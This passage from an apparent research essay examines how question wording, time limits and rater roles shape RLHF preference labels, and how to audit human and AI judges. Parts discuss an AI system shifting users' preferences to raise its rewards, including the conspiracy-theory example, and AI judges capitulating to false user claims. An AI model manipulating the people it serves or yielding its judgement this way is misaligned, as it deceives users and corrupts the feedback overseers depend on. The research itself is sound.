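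When raters act as an *authority*, their decision counts because of who they are, even if they can't show that it is correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". A lone rater doesn't have this standing, but a random or representative group might, provided the developer agrees to be bound by the result.

Applied to the presentation example, the roles lead to different questions and different ways of dealing with the 70% and the 40%:

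| Role | Question about the two replies | Whom to ask | How to choose between the wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which fits our style guide? | People who judge as the designers do | Keep the one that better matches the designers' choices |
| Evidence about a fact | Which leaves users better prepared? | People who know about public speaking | Keep the one that better predicts how users fare |
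| Evidence about the public | Which would most users rather get? | A representative sample | Keep the one that better predicts what users choose |
| Authority | How should a chatbot talk to a frightened person? | A random or representative group | Use a procedure that the group can accept as fair |

When several raters vote on a fact, the conditions they work under can determine whether voting makes the labels better or worse. If five independent raters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The evaluators who had three minutes to check an answer against a long passage were right less than half the time, so a majority vote among them would probably have made the labels worse.

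Problems arise when developers combine the roles carelessly. Coyne argues that authority and extension are incompatible because choosing raters who agree with the designers removes the independence that gave the raters their authority. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers simply want raters to follow the facts. Evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept partly because it tends to be right and partly because of how the court selected the jurors.

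Vague instructions can mix the roles unintentionally. If raters are told that answers should be "helpful", one may apply what she takes to be company policy, another may apply his own view, and a third may guess what the public thinks. A company can also mix the roles to its advantage, by presenting labels as the public's verdict after its own staff have filtered the raters. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because the company seems to hand over responsibility that it has kept.

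Coyne would leave matters of style mostly to the designers, because they have a stake in how their product talks and style involves no facts to get wrong. Factual accuracy calls for evidence, and politically controversial questions call for authority. But the two replies differ in both advice and tone. Coyne would have raters judge such dimensions separately, each under conditions that suit it. Someone must then decide how much tone matters compared with advice. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests that any of the three roles could supply the weights, which leaves open which role should do so.

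Naming the role also doesn't always settle which wording to use. A developer who wants to know what the public prefers, but can't observe what users would choose, still has two figures and no independent way to check them. Economists face a similar problem when shoppers or savers choose differently under different conditions, and they have developed formal ways to handle it.

### Counting only choices that are never contradicted

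Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule. (They published the final version in 2009.) They describe each choice by two things: the set of options, and an *ancillary condition*, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how anyone evaluates the options. Examples are the order of presentation, a default, or an arbitrary number that the person has just seen. Their rule is

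A is better than B for a person if, in every admissible condition where both are available, she never chooses B

Suppose one rater judges the two replies under both wordings. If she picks the brisk one both times, it is better for her. If her choice changes with the wording, neither reply is better, and the rule does not choose between them.

If a rater picks a reply from a set under any admissible condition, the rule won't rank another reply in that set above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of replies. They also show that when people's choices are only slightly inconsistent, the results come close to those of ordinary economics.

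Their rule can't produce circular preferences either. Suppose that a rater never picks B when A is available, never picks C when B is available, and never picks A when C is available. Faced with all three, she could not pick any of them, but she has to pick one, so such a circle is impossible. But the argument relies on her choosing among all three answers, and most preference labels compare only two. With pairs alone, she could pick A over B, B over C and C over A every time, so the guarantee would fail.

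Random error is another difficulty for labels. Even a rater who picks her favourite answer 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of picking it all ten times in ten showings (0.95 to the tenth power). If she slipped once, the rule would give no answer despite her strong preference. A developer would have to allow for such slips before applying the rule, for example by testing whether the rarer choice occurs more often than error would explain.

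### Which conditions are admissible?

The rule settles fewer comparisons as more conditions are included, so it matters which ones a developer may leave out. Bernheim and Rangel most readily accept excluding a choice when the person misperceived her options because she overlooked something, forgot it or predicted the consequences wrongly. In one of their examples, someone chooses x when he hears the options described and y when part of the description is in writing. If it turns out that the room was dark, his choice of x is the better guide to his preference. Likewise, when American visitors to Britain look left and step into traffic coming from the right, their mistake about the traffic means the choice doesn't show what they prefer.

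A developer could use this ground to exclude labels from raters whose screens cut off the end of the brisk reply. The same ground doesn't apply to "better" and "worse", since both groups saw the full text and understood the question.

Other grounds for deciding which answer counts are weaker. Favouring simple choices because they may be more reliable would favour comparisons of two options, where the rule can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Following the rater's most frequent choice is also a problem, because the frequency depends on how the developer counts the conditions, and she may think best in a rare one.

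Asking the rater which of her two answers should count produces one more choice, made under conditions of its own, as Bernheim and Rangel point out. If those conditions are also open to dispute, someone could ask her which answer to that second question should count, and there is no obvious place to stop. The user with the presentation illustrates the difficulty. The evening before, he wants comfort, and a week later he wishes the chatbot had told him to practise. If he decides between these judgements when he is calm, he relies on judging from a distance, and the value of doing so is already in doubt. People who trust the calm judgement say that panic distorts his thinking, but others can reply that only someone who is frightened knows what comfort is worth, and his choices alone can't settle which side is right.

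A change of wording is an ancillary condition, and the rule applies to it, only if the question stays the same. The rewording in the delivery game changed the question.

### Starting from people who don't follow the wording

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, object that developers of policy seldom see the same person choose under several conditions, and that Bernheim and Rangel's approach reveals nothing about the people whose choices change. Their own method needs only one choice per person. It relies on four assumptions, which for the two replies would be:

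- The wording doesn't change which reply a rater prefers.
- Chance decides which wording each rater sees.
- Raters who would choose the same reply under both wordings prefer that reply.
- The wording pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

If "better" can only push people towards the warm reply, then the 40% of raters who pick it under "worse" would also pick it under "better". Likewise, the 30% who pick the brisk reply under "better" would also pick it under "worse". The remaining 30% must change their answer with the wording.

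| Raters | "Which is better?" | "Which is worse?" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour the warm reply | Favour warm | Favour warm | 40% |
| Always favour the brisk reply | Favour brisk | Favour brisk | 30% |
| Follow the wording | Favour warm | Favour brisk | 30% |

Nobody needs to know which group a particular rater belongs to. Among consistent raters, the share who prefer the warm reply is

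40 / (40 + 30) = 57%

A reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from both wordings would learn a score gap of 0.20, because 55% of those labels would be for the warm reply. The consistent raters' labels imply a gap of 0.29. The difference is small here, but mixing the two wordings evenly always pulls the result towards a tie.

The other 30% could prefer either the brisk reply or the warm one, so anywhere from 40% to 70% of all raters could prefer the warm one. Even under these assumptions, a developer can't tell which reply the majority prefers.

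Without the fourth assumption, the range becomes much wider. Some raters might react against the wording, favouring the warm reply only when they hear "worse". They would look like consistent raters but wouldn't be. Goldin and Reck derive limits for this case:

lowest possible share = 40% − (100% − 70%) = 10%
highest possible share = 40% + 70%, capped at 100%

Even a majority under both wordings would not be conclusive. If 60% chose the warm reply under one wording and 70% under the other, as few as 30% might actually prefer it.

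A developer can narrow the range by using what is known about the raters. Suppose half of them are experienced, and 30% of this group choose the warm reply under one wording and 45% under the other. Among the new raters, the shares are 50% and 95%. The pooled figures are still 40% and 70%. Among consistent raters, 35% of the experienced ones and 91% of the new ones prefer the warm reply. If the raters who follow the wording have the same preferences as the consistent raters in their group, the overall share is the average of the two, or 63%. This is higher than the 57% among all consistent raters because new raters follow the wording more often, so they are underrepresented among the consistent ones.

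The adjustment depends on the assumption that followers resemble the consistent raters in their group. Goldin and Reck examined data on employees whose pension plan either enrolled them by default or required them to sign up, and found that sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether people preferred to enrol. Something similar could happen with labels, for instance if people with mild preferences follow the wording and people who dislike gushing do not.

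Another option is to vary something that affects how many people follow the wording without changing what they prefer. Time pressure is one suggestion, but raters with more time may also notice new facts and change their answers for reasons unrelated to the wording.

The method also can't detect mistakes that stay the same across conditions. The rater who doesn't know the painkiller dose makes the same wrong choice under either wording, so under Goldin and Reck's third assumption it would count as her preference. They acknowledge that their approach can remove only the effects of conditions researchers have varied.

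People may also disagree about whether the followers have a preference to discover. If those raters constructed their answers on the spot, it may make no sense to ask what they "really" prefer. Goldin and Reck say that on this view the analysis ends with the 57% figure for the consistent raters. A developer would then let 70% of the raters decide, and would need a reason to exclude the rest, who are also affected by the decision.

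### The case for informed judgement

The problem with the painkiller label seems easy to solve. We can tell the rater the correct dose and count her informed choice, because that choice serves her goal better.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe how an AI system could extend this idea, aiming first at what a person would prefer if she knew more, and then at what she would come to want if she thought harder about her values. They consider this a partial solution. It works when people learn facts or reason better, but it does not settle cases in which values themselves change through drift, a deliberate decision or adaptation to circumstances, because the later values need not be better informed than the earlier ones. In a small example from the kidney study, some participants kept changing the weight they gave to different facts, and nothing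 showed that their last session was wiser than their first.

A developer could tell raters how users fared after receiving each of the two replies. If the warm reply left users calmer but less prepared, some raters would switch to the brisk one because they had learned something. The developer could then have raters spend an hour discussing whether chatbots should comfort people at all. Some would switch after that too, perhaps because they now valued independence more. The first change has the same justification as the correct dose, but the second needs a different one, such as that the raters hold authority and ought to hear each other's reasons before they decide.

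### Paternalism

One objection is that appealing to what people would want if they were better informed can become an excuse for ignoring what they do want. Bernheim and Rangel reserve the strongest form of paternalism for extreme cases, such as dementia or early childhood, where nearly all of a person's choices are suspect. Even then, they would rely on the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound.

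Informing raters is milder, since each rater still makes her own choice, but the rater is usually not the user. If raters choose the brisk reply after an hour of discussion, the chatbot may become brisk with people who never had that discussion and would have preferred comfort. This objection is somewhat weaker if users can ask for a kinder answer and get one, but not where they can't easily tell what the training removed.

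A developer could also choose the conditions that produce the result it wants, even while leaving every rater better informed than before. It could show raters three true findings that favour the brisk reply and leave out two that favour the warm one. It could also keep the discussion going until opinion turned in its favour, and then stop.

Under Bernheim and Rangel's partial defence, anyone who excludes a condition should say so, give evidence that people misread their options in it, and let critics check how the results change when it is included. This makes it harder to discard choices merely because they are inconvenient. It protects less against biased additions, because a developer who supplies selective information can claim to be correcting a misunderstanding.

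### When influence creates the preference

An AI system can also change a person's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting a person's evaluation of the same event depend on a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of the same at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so by the third step influencing him has brought its total above zero.

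Bob sincerely prefers the conspiracies after the change, though he would have been appalled before it. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no behaviour is best by the standards of every state the person could reach. They add that the same mathematics can describe a change that most people would welcome. A user who at first prefers brisk replies might come to prefer warm ones after months of receiving them. Her ratings could be identical whether she has learned that encouragement helps her or has come to depend on it.

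They compare eight ways of deciding which state should count, and find flaws in all of them. Four matter most for preference labels:

- *The final state.* Looking back, people often judge more wisely. But a system that is scored this way gains by changing the judge. Standard RLHF for language models resembles this option, since raters judge after reading the answer, and flattery, an authoritative tone or hidden information can all influence them.
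- *The initial state.* This ignores later changes, including good ones. A therapy chatbot that learned its user's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy habits of thought might go on encouraging them.
- *A privileged state*, which someone has identified as the right one. Informed judgement belongs here. Somebody has to make that identification, and serving the privileged state can still push the person away from it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it.
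- *Every state at once.* The system may act only if each state the person could reach would judge the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This permits influence that is clearly beneficial, but when the states disagree sharply, doing nothing may be the only option left.

Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which requires unanimity across conditions, the last option requires unanimity across possible selves, so both are least useful where the conflict is greatest. But a decision is less urgent for preference labels than it is during a conversation. A developer can leave a disputed pair out of the training data or record it as contested, while a chatbot has to say something to the user.

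A rough test for telling information from manipulation is whether a person keeps her new judgement after learning how it came about. A rater who learns that a developer told her the correct dose has no reason to change her label back, but one who learns that she saw only the findings in favour of the brisk reply does. The test has limits, since Bob the conspiracy theorist might be grateful to the system that converted him. It suits a single labelling task better than months of use, because a rater who learns of a trick after an hour probably still has most of her original outlook.

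### Taking choices as they are

One response to these difficulties is to stop looking for a better-informed or more authentic person behind the choices. Bernheim and Rangel's principle is that choices can guide decisions because they are choices, whether or not they reveal any deeper preference or well-being. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim argues that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both run into serious conceptual problems. Respecting choice avoids unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying aims and removes a convenient way for the developer to dismiss people who disagree with it.

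This defence has some appeal for preference labels. Developers already have the label, but nobody can directly observe what a rater would think after ideal reflection. A developer who departs from the label should have to explain why.

But the principle doesn't settle whether the 70% or the 40% should count, because raters made both sets of choices. It also applies more strongly when people choose for themselves. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a planner who decides for someone and is guided by that person's own choices. A hired rater comparing the two replies is choosing for a stranger with a presentation tomorrow. Respect for the rater's freedom is a reason to let her choose her own chatbot's tone, but a weak reason to impose her choice on the stranger. His own choice, say between two replies that the chatbot offers him, would count for more, though the objections about panic and flattery still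 apply.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the search for the right preferences is mistaken from the start, because people construct preferences from values and reasons, so the preferences themselves are not what matters most. They also argue that RLHF, as developers practise it, does not really aim at anyone's preferences, since raters usually judge how well an answer meets some standard, such as following instructions or avoiding harm. A model can learn an approximation of that standard from their labels.

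They illustrate the difference with copyright. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, most may say yes. That answer tells the developer what users enjoy, but not whether the model should write such stories. People who weigh everything, including the claims of copyright holders, may conclude that it shouldn't, and a fair procedure might even give those holders a veto. Averaging can also go wrong when raters do judge against a standard. If most raters fail to notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their combined judgments of harm will learn to overlook them too. It may be better to give more weight to the people who would be harmed, who also tend to know more about the harm.

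Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone affected can agree to. A general-purpose chatbot would follow the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it admits when options are hard to compare. It respects people's values, lets them change without manipulating them, and takes other people's interests into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scores learned from preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one consideration against another.

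On this view, the dispute over the two replies is about what a good assistant would say to someone frightened the night before a talk. It might comfort him briefly and then help him practise, or ask which he would find more useful. Raters who must choose between the two existing replies can't suggest either of these, so part of their disagreement may come from the options rather than the raters.

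The proposal gives developers a reason to prefer some feedback conditions to others. If raters are supposed to recognise good assistance, they should know what the user needed and what happened next, and they should not be asked about their personal taste. Raters in this role are a source of evidence in Coyne's sense, while the people who agree on the standard hold the authority.

Asking stakeholders to agree on standards for an assistant doesn't remove the dependence on conditions. When they discuss what a good assistant owes a frightened user, their answers will also depend on the wording of the question, the time they have and the facts they are given. For example, 70% might endorse "a good assistant comforts people", but only 40% might endorse it when the question mentions that comfort can replace preparation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate such standards openly, which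 at least lets them challenge the question, unlike raters who can only choose between two replies.

They also doubt that everyone needs to agree on one standard, and favour many AI systems for different purposes. A coaching app could be brisk and a companion app warm, and users would know which they had chosen. That would settle much of the dispute over tone, but it wouldn't help with the painkiller, because every app needs to give the right dose.

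## How can the quality of feedback conditions be assessed?

A developer who knows what the labels are for still has to check whether the way they are collected serves that purpose. Labels are *reliable* if raters give the same answer again under the same conditions, and *valid* if the answer measures what the developer wants to know. A rater who has the wrong painkiller dose in mind can be reliable, but her labels will mislead the developer about which answer is medically correct.

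*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scheme from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. It adds two properties: how well labels match a benchmark, such as a set of expert judgements, and how stable they are when someone changes the task in a way that shouldn't matter.

The reliability of raters' choices also limits how accurately a reward model can predict them, so a retest is needed to tell a weak model from inconsistent raters. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of participants' clear preferences, and in the retest participants themselves repeated only 73.9% of such choices. If they were equally firm on every pair, they would pick their usual answer about 85% of the time, so a perfect model would score 85%. If they had firm preferences on some pairs and guessed on the rest,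 no model could score above 74%. Both ceilings are rough because the retest was small.

### Asking again, rewording and reversing

The simplest tests change something that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the answer stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues score three of them with one formula:

consistency = items on which the rater gives the same answer both times / items asked twice

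A repeat test changes only the time, a rewording test changes the wording, and an order test swaps the positions of the two answers. One suggested rule for a 100-point scale is to count scores within about 15 points of each other as the same.

They recommend separating repeats by at least 20 other items, so that raters don't simply remember their answer, and giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeated items. With only 20 repeats, a rater who agrees with herself 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%, and someone flipping a coin could score from 30% to 70%. Twenty repeats from each of a hundred raters give a good estimate for the whole group, but one rater's 20 repeats are weak grounds for dismissing that rater.

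A rewording test depends on someone judging that two versions of a question mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues reject as equivalent the questions of whether a response is accurate and whether it is accurate and complete. But they accept the questions of how harmful a prompt is and how dangerous it is, although an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. If labels differ between those two versions, raters may be answering two different questions correctly. The test also can't show which wording is better. In a small survey they ran, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores after minimal changes of wording, but some of them would presumably also have changed their scores if the same question had been repeated exactly.

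Reversing the order of the answers can expose a habit that raters can't report. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason. Many developers could run this test with little extra work by randomising which answer appears on the left and recording its position. Randomising stops position from favouring one answer across the dataset, but labels that follow position still add noise.

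The table below covers six hypothetical raters with different habits. It gives the share of matching answers each would produce in the three tests, and the share of correct choices each would make on pairs where the developer knows which answer is right. In those pairs, the correct answer is on the left half the time and is the longer one half the time.

| Rater | Same pair again | Question reworded | Answers swapped | Known-answer pairs |
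|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left-hand answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Follows whatever the question stresses | 100% | As low as 0% | 100% | Depends on the question |
| Believes a medical myth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% on that subject |
| Careful, but torn on close calls | 68% on close calls | 68% on close calls | 68% on close calls | Near 100% |

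On a close call, the careful rater picks her favoured answer four times in five, so two independent choices would match 68% of the time. A developer who ran only the first three tests would rank her below the rater who believes the myth.

### Related items and different readings

If someone has a settled view about violence, their scores for several violent requests should be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring this consistency by correlating a rater's scores on items that concern the same value. But if a developer correlates each of k items on a theme with every other, the result is always −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for five items, whatever the rater answered. The test works if the developer pairs the items in advance, for example two requests on each of ten themes, and correlates the scores for the first request in each pair with those for the second. A low correlation may mean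 that the rater has no coherent position, or that she sees a difference between the paired requests that the developer missed.

Researchers can also use related items to test whether labels change when they should. In four pairs of requests from PluriHarms, the researchers judged one request to be clearly more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, a rater scored the one judged more harmful more than 15 points lower. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a version in which they abuse the cat for days and the text describes its injuries. Carelessness seems a more likely explanation than an unusual view of cruelty, but this test also depends on the researchers' judgment of which differences should matter.

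None of these tests detects raters who understand a criterion differently, such as those who took "helpful" to mean comforting when a user asked about her dog's kidney disease. *Differential item functioning* analysis, developed for exams and surveys, compares people from different groups who match on the quality being measured to see whether they still answer a particular item differently.

To apply it to the dog example, a developer could ask three questions about the two answers: which is more informative, which is more comforting, and which is more helpful. She would then keep only the raters who agree that the explanation is more informative and the consolation more comforting. If 75% of the veterinary nurses among them call the explanation more helpful, but only 45% of the pet owners do, the groups treat the third question differently. In a regression the difference appears as the group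 term c:

log-odds of choosing the explanation = a + b × (answers to the related questions) + c × (1 for nurses, 0 for owners)

Here c is log(75/25) − log(45/55), or about 1.3. With real data, the developer would use many pairs of answers, since a difference on one pair might come from something peculiar to that pair.

The analysis can't show whether the nurses interpret "helpful" differently or interpret it the same way and care less about comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria, which may settle this. The analysis also detects only differences between groups that the developer has thought to compare. If 60% of nurses and 60% of owners take "helpful" to mean informative, and the rest of both groups take it to mean comforting, c is zero even though raters within each group disagree about what the word means.

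### Checks against something outside the labels

The tests so far compare labels with other labels. Seeding a batch, which means including items with known answers, adds a standard that doesn't come from the raters. The easiest seeds only catch inattention of the kind seen in PRISM, where one person gave 91 points to a reply that merely repeated the user's words. Harder seeds can test the feedback conditions. If raters with one minute miss the error in a fluent answer and raters with ten minutes find it, the short deadline is lowering the quality of the labels. Seeds don't help with taste or values, and they overstate quality if raters recognise them and take more care over them than over other items.

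Another check is to give a few hundred ordinary pairs to raters who have more time, reference material and knowledge of what the user needed. The rate at which ordinary labels match theirs has to be compared with the rate at which the informed raters match each other. Suppose ordinary labels match theirs 70% of the time. If two informed raters match each other 72% of the time, the extra time and information hardly matter on these pairs, but if they match 90% of the time, ordinary raters are missing much of what informed raters agree on. The comparison can't detect mistakes that both groups share or show whether a change in values is an improvement.

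A developer can also ask raters later whether they still endorse their labels. This can reveal choices that people regret once they know more, as the shoppers did when they learned what they had bought, but not errors that nobody has pointed out. The rater with the wrong dose will keep endorsing her label if she never learns the right one.

How the developer asks raters about their earlier labels also matters. Wu's human raters mostly failed to notice a swapped answer when it was the only one on the screen. A follow-up should therefore show both answers without the old label, ask the rater to choose again, and only then reveal the old label and ask about any difference. The rater's response is still a judgement made under particular conditions, and a wish to look consistent may affect it.

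### An audit, step by step

Developers can use repeated and seeded items to monitor labelling as it happens, but they need an experiment to find out whether a condition changes the labels. For example, an experiment could test whether a one-minute limit makes raters favour confident answers.

1. Collect many pairs in which one answer is more confident than the other. Include some where the developer knows which answer is correct, with the confident one wrong in half of them.
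2. Randomly assign each rater to one minute or ten minutes per pair. Letting people choose would mix the effect of time with the kind of person who wants more of it.
3. Give both groups the same pairs and instructions, and randomise which answer appears on the left.
4. Decide in advance what to compare, here the share of choices that go to the more confident answer. The share that goes to "answer A" would be useless, because A is just a position on the screen and should get about half the choices in both groups.
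5. Count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who gave up partway. If impatient raters quit the ten-minute group, the ones who remain are not comparable with the others.

The developer also has to decide how many labels to buy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent labels in each condition is

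n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If careful raters pick the confident answer 60% of the time and hurried raters pick it 65% of the time, an audit needs about 1,470 labels per condition, or 2,940 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take about four times as many labels. A smaller audit that finds "no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence that the condition doesn't matter.

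One person's labels tend to resemble each other, so the Kish design effect also applies to the labels from each rater. If each person labels 20 pairs and ρ is 0.05, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, and the audit needs about 2,870 labels from 144 raters per condition. Using few pairs causes a similar problem, since the result may hold only for those pairs.

Suppose the audit finds the expected 60% and 65%. With 1,470 independent labels per condition, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. If each rater supplied 20 of those labels, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 9.9 points, and the developer could barely rule out a difference of zero.

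The average can also hide changes that cancel out. Extra time might lead raters towards the confident answer on medical questions and away from it on legal ones, so the developer should compare results by subject as well.

Random assignment shows that the time limit changed the labels but not which labels are better, so the audit includes pairs with known answers. If allowing ten minutes raises accuracy on these pairs from 65% to 80%, that is a good reason to allow more time on factual questions. It is a weaker reason to allow more time for comparing the warm and brisk replies, which have no answer key.

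An audit can measure the separate effects of extra time and reference material by assigning raters to four groups (neither, time only, material only, both). If it only gave one group both, it couldn't tell how much each contributed. With four groups, the same labels can be used to estimate both effects.

### Which records to keep

Many of these tests are impossible on existing datasets because nobody saved the necessary details. For each label, a dataset should record:

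- a code for the rater that doesn't reveal a name but stays the same across sessions
- when the pair appeared and when the rater answered
- which answer was on the left, and where the pair came in the session
- the exact wording of the question, the answer format and the version of the instructions
- workload: hours worked, breaks, and what the rater did beforehand
- pay, any help on the screen, and the condition the rater was assigned to
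- ties, skipped pairs and answers of "unsure"

A developer needs a stable code for each rater to match repeated answers and correct for several labels from one person. The time of each label matters too, because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that sudden changes in the labels may coincide with a new rubric, vendor policy or model version. These records could also show whether a rater's choices drift during a long session or after a run of distressing prompts. A match in timing can suggest a cause but doesn't prove it, since a new rubric and a new set of prompts may be introduced on the same day.

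*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how research papers report their use of human annotators, treats annotation within one paper as separate experiments when the paper uses different groups of annotators for different tasks, pays them differently, or runs rounds with separate guidelines. A developer could use a similar rule to decide what counts as one dataset, and give each batch its own identifier so that later users don't unknowingly merge data from the first week of a contract with data from the fifth.

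Detailed records can put raters at risk. A rater's code, combined with working hours and earlier tasks, may be enough to identify them, and an employer could use the data to punish slow workers. A company can restrict access to the full records and publish summaries, which would still be more than most companies publish now.

### Applying the tests to AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that compares answers in place of a person. It doesn't get tired and can receive the same prompt every time, so its conditions are easy to repeat, even if the prompt is badly designed.

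Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges, including leading models released up to April 2026. One judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet it favoured one position by roughly 69 to 31 across pairs shown in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder position bias. These judges resemble the imaginary rater who often picks the left-hand answer. High repeatability also depends partly on the temperature setting. The researchers ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They cite earlier work in which models gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at that setting, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

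The judges ranked differently when they were tested against known answers instead of human preferences. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges at matching human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people might get one that is poor at identifying correct answers.

Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement overstates how well AI judges perform, because some agreement occurs by chance. They are right, but their figures exaggerate the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences 85% of the time, and they report 0.51 after correcting for chance. Correcting for the one-in-three rate of chance agreement they describe would give 0.77. They left ties out of the raw figure and seem to have kept them in the corrected one, which probably explains much of the gap.

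Reiter and colleagues tested how the design of a labelling task affects the labels. Seven language models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 designs, three times each. The definitions stayed the same, but the designs varied in whether the model answered both questions together, whether it saw one tweet or six at once, and whether it had to state its confidence. Median chance-corrected agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs, 0.76 between designs and 0.54 with the majority of human raters. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

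When human raters labelled the same tweets under five versions of the task, the share they flagged varied less than it did for the models, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points compared with nearly 6. This comparison is rough because the human and AI designs differed. There was also no simple correction, because showing six tweets at once raised the rate of hate-speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. Asking the models for their confidence didn't solve the problem either, because the request itself changed the labels. Their stated confidence was also more closely related to whether they would repeat an answer than to whether people agreed with it.

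Tests of this kind check that a judge ignores changes that shouldn't matter, so a judge that gave every pair the same verdict would pass them all. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that research on the causes of judge bias has relied on edits that shouldn't change the verdict, and has not tested whether judges respond to edits that should reverse it. For example, a one-word edit from "this drug helps some patients" to "this drug helps all patients" can make a correct answer false.

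Wu tested whether fifteen AI judges would stand by their choices. Each compared 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. In a follow-up message, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the answer it had in fact rejected, and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. In another version, Wu named the model's real choice but said that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. The median model then gave way in 91.4% of trials. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the test for two.)

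Models often relied on their earlier reasoning in the conversation to notice the false statement. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Three other models got significantly worse, while six remained almost perfect. Wu concludes that some models were matching text rather than monitoring their own judgement. Another possibility is that they were obeying the user, who had asked them to defend a particular answer.

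These rates make later endorsement a poor test for AI judges, because the reply depends so much on how the developer phrases the question. They are not error rates for AI labels, since a system that asks once and records the verdict never sends the follow-up.

A more direct test is to compare AI judges with the people they stand in for. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model was given the same questions and stored personal details as the participants' chatbot, but predicted only 59.6% of the participants' clear preferences. The automatic judges in that study also favoured the personalised answers much more often than the participants did, a consistent bias that repeating the same prompt would have reproduced.

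### Is it worth the cost?

Ghafouri and colleagues say that developers can start small if the full set of checks would cost too much, as it might for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of labels. Their lightest scheme repeats 5% to 8% of items. At 50 cents per label, 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about 7% of judgements were repeats. The most thorough scheme includes retests after a week or two, comparisons between groups, and interviews. It adds at least half to the cost, and they reserve it for important datasets and research.

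Some of the estimates are optimistic. The estimate for writing 1,000 pairs of equivalent wordings is two to four hours of skilled work, or 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which is too little time to check that two questions mean the same thing.

The audit of the time limit would also be affordable. One label in each pair takes one minute and the other takes ten, so 1,470 pairs need about 270 hours. At $14 an hour, the rate in the memory study, that is roughly $3,800, or $7,400 after allowing for 20 labels per rater. Vendors charge more than they pay their workers, but even several times that sum is small compared with the $500,000 Lambert gives for a typical small contract. The cost of repeated audits is harder to control, because a result for one set of instructions may not hold for the next. A developer can't audit every change, so it makes sense to begin with the conditions most likely to shift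 many labels in the same direction.

Selecting raters by background won't replace testing. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency. They say it is still an open question how much testing is needed to improve a dataset noticeably.

### The charge of circularity

A deeper objection is that developers recognise good conditions by the labels those conditions produce. A company might decide that giving raters ten minutes per label is better than giving them one because the slower labels agree with its experts. But if it chose those experts because it already liked their judgements, the comparison would only confirm the company's own opinion.

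Developers usually test a reward model on labels that they kept out of training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that if those labels come from the same raters under the same conditions, the test can't reveal any bias the raters share, because the model gets credit for reproducing it. Reversing 10% of the labels used to train Wu's reward models barely affected their ordinary accuracy, but statistical comparison with models trained on unaltered labels could detect the change. A developer who has only the altered labels can't make that comparison.

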